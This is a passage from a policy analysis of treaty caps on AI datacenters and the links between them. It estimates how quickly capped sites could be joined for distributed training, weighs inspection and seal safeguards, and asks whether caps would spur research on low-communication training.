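Build times for a new campus also vary widely. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives about two years for OpenAI's site in Abilene, but reports that xAI, which had been told to expect two years, built the first Colossus in 122 days. For gigawatt-scale campuses, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives just over a year to about 3.6 years. Campuses can also open in phases, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecasts 18 months between the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater and full operation.

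Linking existing sites is therefore much faster than building a campus if fiber already joins them, but it may save no time if fiber doesn't. Gaps in the network are becoming rarer because carriers are laying fiber ahead of demand. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* describes a program of 8,000 route miles (about 13,000 kilometers), including new routes from Atlanta to Ashburn and from Omaha to Chicago. Zayo will keep spare capacity on them for future customers.

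### Ten sites of 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a treaty caps each site at 10,000 accelerators and a company has ten sites at the cap. If it links them all with a multi-site efficiency of 0.9, the joint run has the effect of

10 × 10,000 × 0.9 = 90,000 accelerators at one site.

If the accelerators are H100s at 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 290 days on one site and, assuming an efficiency of 0.9, about 32 days on all ten. Nvidia measured an efficiency of 0.96 for two sites, but Google's experiments with eight copies of a small model imply that DiLoCo wasted about 27% of the computation. With that loss, the ten sites would match 73,000 accelerators and finish in about 40 days, still more than seven times as fast as one site.

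Ordinary synchronous training would need about 3 Tbit/s per site with batches of 63 million tokens, or 55 Tbit/s if the model had DeepSeek-V3's share of inactive parameters. Few sites would have that much capacity to spare on links built for other purposes. But low-communication training could work over a single 100 Gbit/s connection at each site, a typical speed for a link at a datacenter's edge. With 4-bit updates, the sites could complete a full exchange every eight steps, or every 140 steps for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Both intervals are shorter than the 500 steps between exchanges in DiLoCo's first experiments.

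Sites that already share storage or user traffic start closer to a joint run because they have working fiber and routers at both ends, and staff who know how to keep the connection steady. If the treaty exempts that traffic from the cap, the existing link may already be fast enough for low-communication training, in which case the breakout time is only the time needed to prepare the software. If the treaty caps all traffic, the developer still has to remove the limiters, but it needs no new equipment. It also doesn't have to wait for every link to be ready, since sites can join while a run is in progress.

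### Time to detect and respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development. If one secretly resumes, the other can answer by resuming too, but the answer comes in time only if

**time to detect + time to respond < time for the cheater to catch up**

At the start of the pause, the trailing country in Gan's example would need 12 months to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so that time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

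Gan's model assumes that the cheater can resume at full speed immediately. If the cheater first has to link its sites, the other country has more time to respond. Gan calculates that voluntary cooperation needs a response window of at least 6.9 months, so the agreement fails before the end of the second year. By the same numbers, a delay of about five weeks would be enough to save the agreement at that point, if the cheater made no progress in the meantime. This suggests that even a modest delay can matter, but it is only a rough guide because the inputs are illustrative and the cheater could do some training on single sites.

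The next table adds the breakout time to the length of the run for the ten sites. The larger run uses the forum estimate of 1.5 × 10^27 operations and would take almost 12 years on one site.

| Breakout time | Run of 10^26 operations ends after | Run of 1.5 × 10^27 ends after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 37 days | 16 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 19 months |
| 18 months | 19 months, slower than one site alone | 34 months |

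If breakout takes days, other governments cannot rely on periodic inspections. The smaller run could be over in five weeks, before a monthly inspection had led to any decision. Governments would need continuous monitoring and a response agreed in advance. For the larger run, most of the warning time comes from the training itself, which would take sixteen months. That is long enough to negotiate, impose sanctions or start a competing run, if someone notices the violation early.

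A breakout time of several months would give inspectors a chance to find newly installed equipment and governments time to respond. If breakout took years, even satellite images could help. Low-resolution images of US sites are available about every three days, according to Epoch AI, although clouds can block the view. These images could show trenching or a new campus, but not a change to a router's settings.

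Treaties can also require notice of withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for an agreement that limits training compute, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. Finke bases this on the fastest construction of a frontier datacenter so far, which took about four months, and assumes that building times will not fall. Linking existing sites could take only days, so a state could prepare during the notice period and begin training the day it ended. Other states would also have those four months to prepare, but they would have no notice if the state broke the treaty secretly.

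It is less clear how the others would use that time, and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends at detection. One obvious response is for the other side to link its own capped sites. If its links are equally good, it falls behind only by the time it took to detect the breakout and decide what to do. Each side therefore has a reason to keep spare fiber in case the other breaks out, which shortens the breakout time for both.

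### Safeguards that lengthen the warning

Verifiers can slow a breakout or detect it sooner. Measures that only slow it are useful mainly when they force the developer into a later stage in the table.

The extra latency between distant sites would hardly slow training, but a long new fiber route needs permits from more authorities than a short one. DC Blox's 475-mile route from Myrtle Beach to Atlanta, for example, passes through numerous cities and counties. Distance delays a link only if no suitable fiber exists. Two sites 1,000 kilometers apart on a popular carrier route could be easier to link than two sites 50 kilometers apart in a rural area. A treaty designed to ensure a long breakout time would therefore have to take existing fiber routes into account, and require a new review whenever carriers added routes.

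Removing unused optical equipment could delay relinking by three months to more than a year if the developer had no stock elsewhere. Cutting spare fiber strands could force the developer to lay new fiber, which takes a year or more at commercial speeds. But companies need spare strands for repairs and backup routes, and carriers own many of the others. New routes may also contain empty ducts, which would let crews add cable later without digging a new trench. DC Blox, for example, now installs at least ten ducts at a time and might fill only one at first.

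Inspectors could require developers and carriers to declare their spare transceivers and amplifiers, then check warehouses at random. But linking the ten example sites in a ring takes only about 40 transceivers of 800 Gbit/s for ordinary training of a model that uses all its parameters for every token. A company could hide that many in one room or take them from links that serve customers. Declarations would be more useful for the amplifiers on long routes, because a developer would have to install them at many places along the way.

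A sealed limiter adds almost no delay once a developer is willing to break the seal openly. Lucid Computing expects its traffic shapers to cause a 350-fold slowdown, for example, but that would end when someone removed them. A slow transceiver would cause somewhat more delay, because the developer would need a faster one to replace it. Software limits are the quickest to introduce. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that theirs would take a couple of person-weeks of engineering, but it is easy to falsify.

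A seal is much more useful if breaking it alerts the other party immediately. Cameras and sensors could report continuously, and the treaty could treat a lost signal as a possible violation until inspectors had visited. Equipment failures and cables cut by construction crews would cause false alarms. The verifier could reduce these by looking for other warning signs, such as ten sites losing their signals within the same hour, or a company suddenly withdrawing tens of thousands of accelerators from customers.

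## Whether site caps would speed up research on low-communication training

Caps on sites and on the links between them may encourage research that weakens those caps. A per-site cap rewards methods that make several sites work as one, and a link cap rewards methods that need less bandwidth. Companies would therefore have a lawful reason to write the training software that a state would want ready before it left a treaty and linked its sites.

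A rough calculation suggests that a link cap would create a stronger incentive for this research than a site cap alone. Suppose a developer has five sites, each with 100,000 H100-equivalents that together cost about $3 billion. If it can buy as much fiber as it likes, it can train synchronously. At the 0.96 efficiency that Nvidia measured between two sites, it would lose the output of 20,000 chips, or about $600 million of capacity, and better methods could recover no more than that. If a link cap forces it to use DiLoCo, and the run wastes 27% of its computation, as in Google's experiments with eight copies of a small model, it would lose the output of 135,000 chips, or about $4 billion of capacity. For comparison, Kryś and colleagues estimated in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the main startups in decentralized training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025.

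### Inventing methods and adopting them

A cap could lead researchers to invent new methods, or lead developers to use methods that already exist. Adoption is easier to predict, because developers have not yet used many of the known methods at scale. Epoch AI notes that INTELLECT-1 used only two basic techniques, 8-bit updates and DiLoCo with 100 local steps. Its developer, Prime Intellect, trained the later and larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting. Even a specialist in decentralized training apparently prefers a single cluster when one is available. A per-site cap would remove that option for the largest runs.

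Wider use would probably improve the methods too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who find that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale. If developers had to split their biggest runs across sites, they would soon learn which low-communication methods work at that scale.

Inventing new methods depends less on large sites. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing power used to develop each. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. Nine took almost no computation because they only reorganize the same arithmetic and can be tested without a full training run. The paper does not cover low-communication methods. Those change what the model learns,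 so testing them does require full training runs, but the first DiLoCo experiments used models of no more than 400 million parameters. Compute requirements are rising, and if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the number allowed at a site capped at 10,000.

### Motives that exist without a cap

Researchers already have several reasons to work on training across sites. The best known is the shortage of power in any one place. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google says it aims to keep a run going when hardware fails. Epoch AI says Google DeepMind and Meta can adapt such methods to reuse older hardware.

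Other groups want to combine chips that are scattered among many owners or locations. *GeoPipe* (2025) cites fragmented GPUs and the privacy of companies that rent them as motivations. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) proposes pooling the GPUs of separate institutions to make training more widely accessible.

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, had a similar aim. The team, from a subsidiary of the telecom company China Mobile and the startup Zero Gravity Labs, calculated what happens when three clusters train a 100-billion-parameter model over links of 1 Gbit/s:

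1. Each full exchange at 32 bits per parameter moves about 533 gigabytes between clusters.
2. At 1 Gbit/s, this takes 1.18 hours.
3. If each training step takes one second, 500 local steps take about 0.14 hours.

Slow links would leave the chips idle most of the time, so even with no legal limit involved, the team developed a compression method that combines rounding with a simplified, "low-rank" version of each update.

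China has other reasons to train across datacenters. China Telecom trained a 177-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over a 500-kilometer fiber loop between Beijing and Tianjin. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports 97% to 99% of single-site performance and mentions limited space, energy costs and "East Data, West Computing", a national plan to move computing to the country's west. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3% performance loss with 1,024 GPUs in two datacenters 120 kilometers apart. Both projects improved the network instead of greatly reducing the data sent, so they are better evidence of interest in joining sites than in low-communication training.

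### RAND's case for pooling Europe's chips

European governments may soon support this work for their own reasons. In the RAND report *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) examine three obstacles to frontier training in Europe: power, chips and political coordination. They find that distributed training would substantially ease the power and coordination problems. Smaller sites are easier for utilities to accommodate, and developers can apply for grid connections in several countries at once. Spreading the sites would also spread the benefits among member states, which makes political agreement easier.

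Pooling matters because most European clusters are too small for frontier work by themselves, but it would not give Europe more chips. At the beginning of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation, and the United States had roughly 1.4 million. Counting confirmed and likely projects, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect about 3.2 million in Europe by 2030 and at least 19.4 million in the United States. If Europe could combine all 123,000 without loss, the 10^26-operation run in the earlier example would take about 23 days, and the larger run in the forum estimate would take almost a year.

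The report recommends that the European Union:

- map spare grid capacity and cross-border fiber
- make it easier to connect AI sites to fiber backbones
- speed up and harmonize permits, and approve a set of sites in advance
- clarify how data protection and sovereignty rules apply to training data that crosses borders within the union
- have the European AI Office monitor trends in distributed training

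These measures would prepare the kind of links that a link cap restricts. Such a cap would also hurt Europe more than the United States, which has much larger campuses, so European governments might oppose it. Some preparatory work has begun. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Training of a 32B-Parameter LLM Across Heterogeneous European HPCs* sets out a plan to train a "sovereign" European model across several supercomputers.

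### How fast the field was already growing

The 20-fold annual growth in the largest runs over the internet comes from more chips and money as well as better methods, so it does not measure research alone. Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralized training, which indicates that the field is active but not how fast it is growing. Without yearly figures for papers or research spending, it would be easy to mistake growth that was already under way for an effect of a new cap.

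### Whether export controls changed Chinese research

US export controls on AI chips are the closest precedent, because they also made an input to training scarce. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that China's relative emphasis on efficient computing rose after the October 2022 controls. The increase covered more efficient fine-tuning, faster inference, model compression and AI on small devices.

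The method makes this weak evidence of a change in priorities. For each topic, Jin and colleagues subtracted the US count of author contributions from the Chinese count and tracked how the gap changed after the third quarter of 2022. If China's output doubled in every field while US output stayed level, the gap would widen in every topic, even if no researcher had changed subject. In their data, China's AI output grew sharply relative to that of the United States. "Communication-efficient training" was also only one of 16 search terms in one of six categories, so the result is also weak evidence about methods for slow links.

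DeepSeek's case is a closer parallel to a link cap. It trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), DeepSeek reportedly improved its pipeline and data parallelism to compensate. But this is one company's work inside a datacenter, and DeepSeek might have made some of the same improvements anyway. Chinese developers have also put much of their effort into saving computation and memory rather than reducing traffic between sites. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes their work on new forms of attention (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another) and 4-bit models.

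A 2007 US rule restricting exports to China of goods with military uses provides better causal evidence. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 before it took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the removed ones. Research spending at the affected firms rose by 49% relative to the comparison group, and patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their related patent applications.

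This supports the idea that scarcity can stimulate research, though the firms made or used ordinary industrial goods, and patents are an imperfect measure of useful inventions. Harsher sanctions may hinder research instead. Being put on the US Entity List, an export blacklist, appears to have led Chinese companies to produce fewer and weaker patents.

### Reasons to expect little effect

Google developed DiLoCo when there was no cap to avoid, and the existing reasons to improve it will remain. A per-site cap might add little incentive, especially for companies that can buy enough fiber to train synchronously. A strict cap could even reduce research if it lowered the industry's revenue and investors moved their money elsewhere.

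Some losses may also remain despite further research. Epoch AI interprets Google's results as showing that training with eight copies of a model instead of one takes 1.5 times as much computation to reach the same quality. If that pattern continued, 48 sites would need about 2.1 times as much and 10,000 participants about six times. Copies that train separately inevitably lack some of what the others have learned, and messages between them can shrink only so far before losing useful information, but nobody knows where those limits are.

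Faster research may not matter much to a government determined to cheat, because existing methods may already be good enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a run split among 20 datacenters of 5,000 H100s each. If this cost 30% more than a run at one site, a state could easily afford it.

A per-site cap would probably speed up the adoption of low-communication training much more than the invention of new methods. A link cap is more likely to affect both, because companies with plenty of fiber currently have little need for extreme compression.

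### Adjusting the limits or restricting the research

A government could lower its caps on a fixed schedule. General progress in algorithms might require this even if low-communication methods did not improve. Barnett uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. The bandwidth needed to train an equally capable model synchronously in the same time would then fall by slightly more than half each year, according to the batch-size estimates used earlier.

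A link cap that halved every year would drop from 25 Gbit/s to 0.8 Gbit/s after five years, while companies' ordinary traffic kept growing. A per-site cap that fell threefold a year would go from 100,000 H100-equivalents to about 11,000 in two years. Owners would have to remove chips from campuses that were legal when they built them, and the smaller sites would be hard to find by satellite. The right pace is also uncertain, because the estimates of algorithmic progress cited in *The Closing Window* range from threefold to 60-fold a year. A published schedule would encourage developers to prepare early for the next reduction.

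With periodic reviews, a regulator would not have to guess the pace of progress in advance. Each year, it could train a standard model across several sites at the capped bandwidth and lower the cap if the result came too close to single-site quality. But companies with the best methods would have reason to keep them secret, so the test might lag behind actual practice. Reviews would also have to be frequent, because at 20-fold annual growth, runs over the internet would become 400 times larger in two years.

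Restricting the research itself is the most direct response and the hardest to enforce. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict distributed methods that could enable the development of superintelligence "outside of monitored facilities". A standing body would interpret the restricted categories as new information arrived. Article VIII of another draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, covers distributed and decentralized training methods in general. The first draft's narrower wording seems to leave room for research on linking two monitored campuses, but the same methods would work at hidden sites. Article VIII's broader wording would also cover Google's work on surviving hardware failures.

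Scher catalogs 28 measures for enforcing such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and AI systems that review a company's code. Experiments on fewer than about eight H100s would still be effectively undetectable, though large-scale tests would be easier to find. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. A ban could not withdraw methods that are already public, and researchers might move to countries that refuse monitoring. *The Closing Window* also warns that restrictions on people would become much less effective once AI systems could do the research.

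### How to tell whether a cap made the difference

Researchers would need to start collecting data several years before a cap took effect, because companies would respond as soon as a government announced it. The study of the 2007 export rule suggests one approach. If a draft cap applied to sites above 50,000 accelerators and the final cap only to those above 100,000, researchers could compare companies with sites between the two thresholds to companies with sites above both. The comparison would be weak, because only about a dozen companies do frontier training and a published method helps all of them.

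Measuring the methods directly would be more informative. Each year, researchers could use the best public method to train the same model across the same number of sites, and record the bandwidth needed to match single-site quality. If that figure fell threefold per year before the cap and tenfold per year afterward, while research on other kinds of efficiency kept its old pace, the cap would be a plausible cause. If the required bandwidth stayed on its old trend but a much larger share of frontier training moved to several sites, the cap would have increased use of the methods without speeding up research on them.

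Anyone using publication data should count papers on low-communication training as a share of all AI papers, to avoid the problem with raw counts in the Chinese data. A falling share would still be ambiguous, because companies might have abandoned the research or decided it was too valuable to publish.
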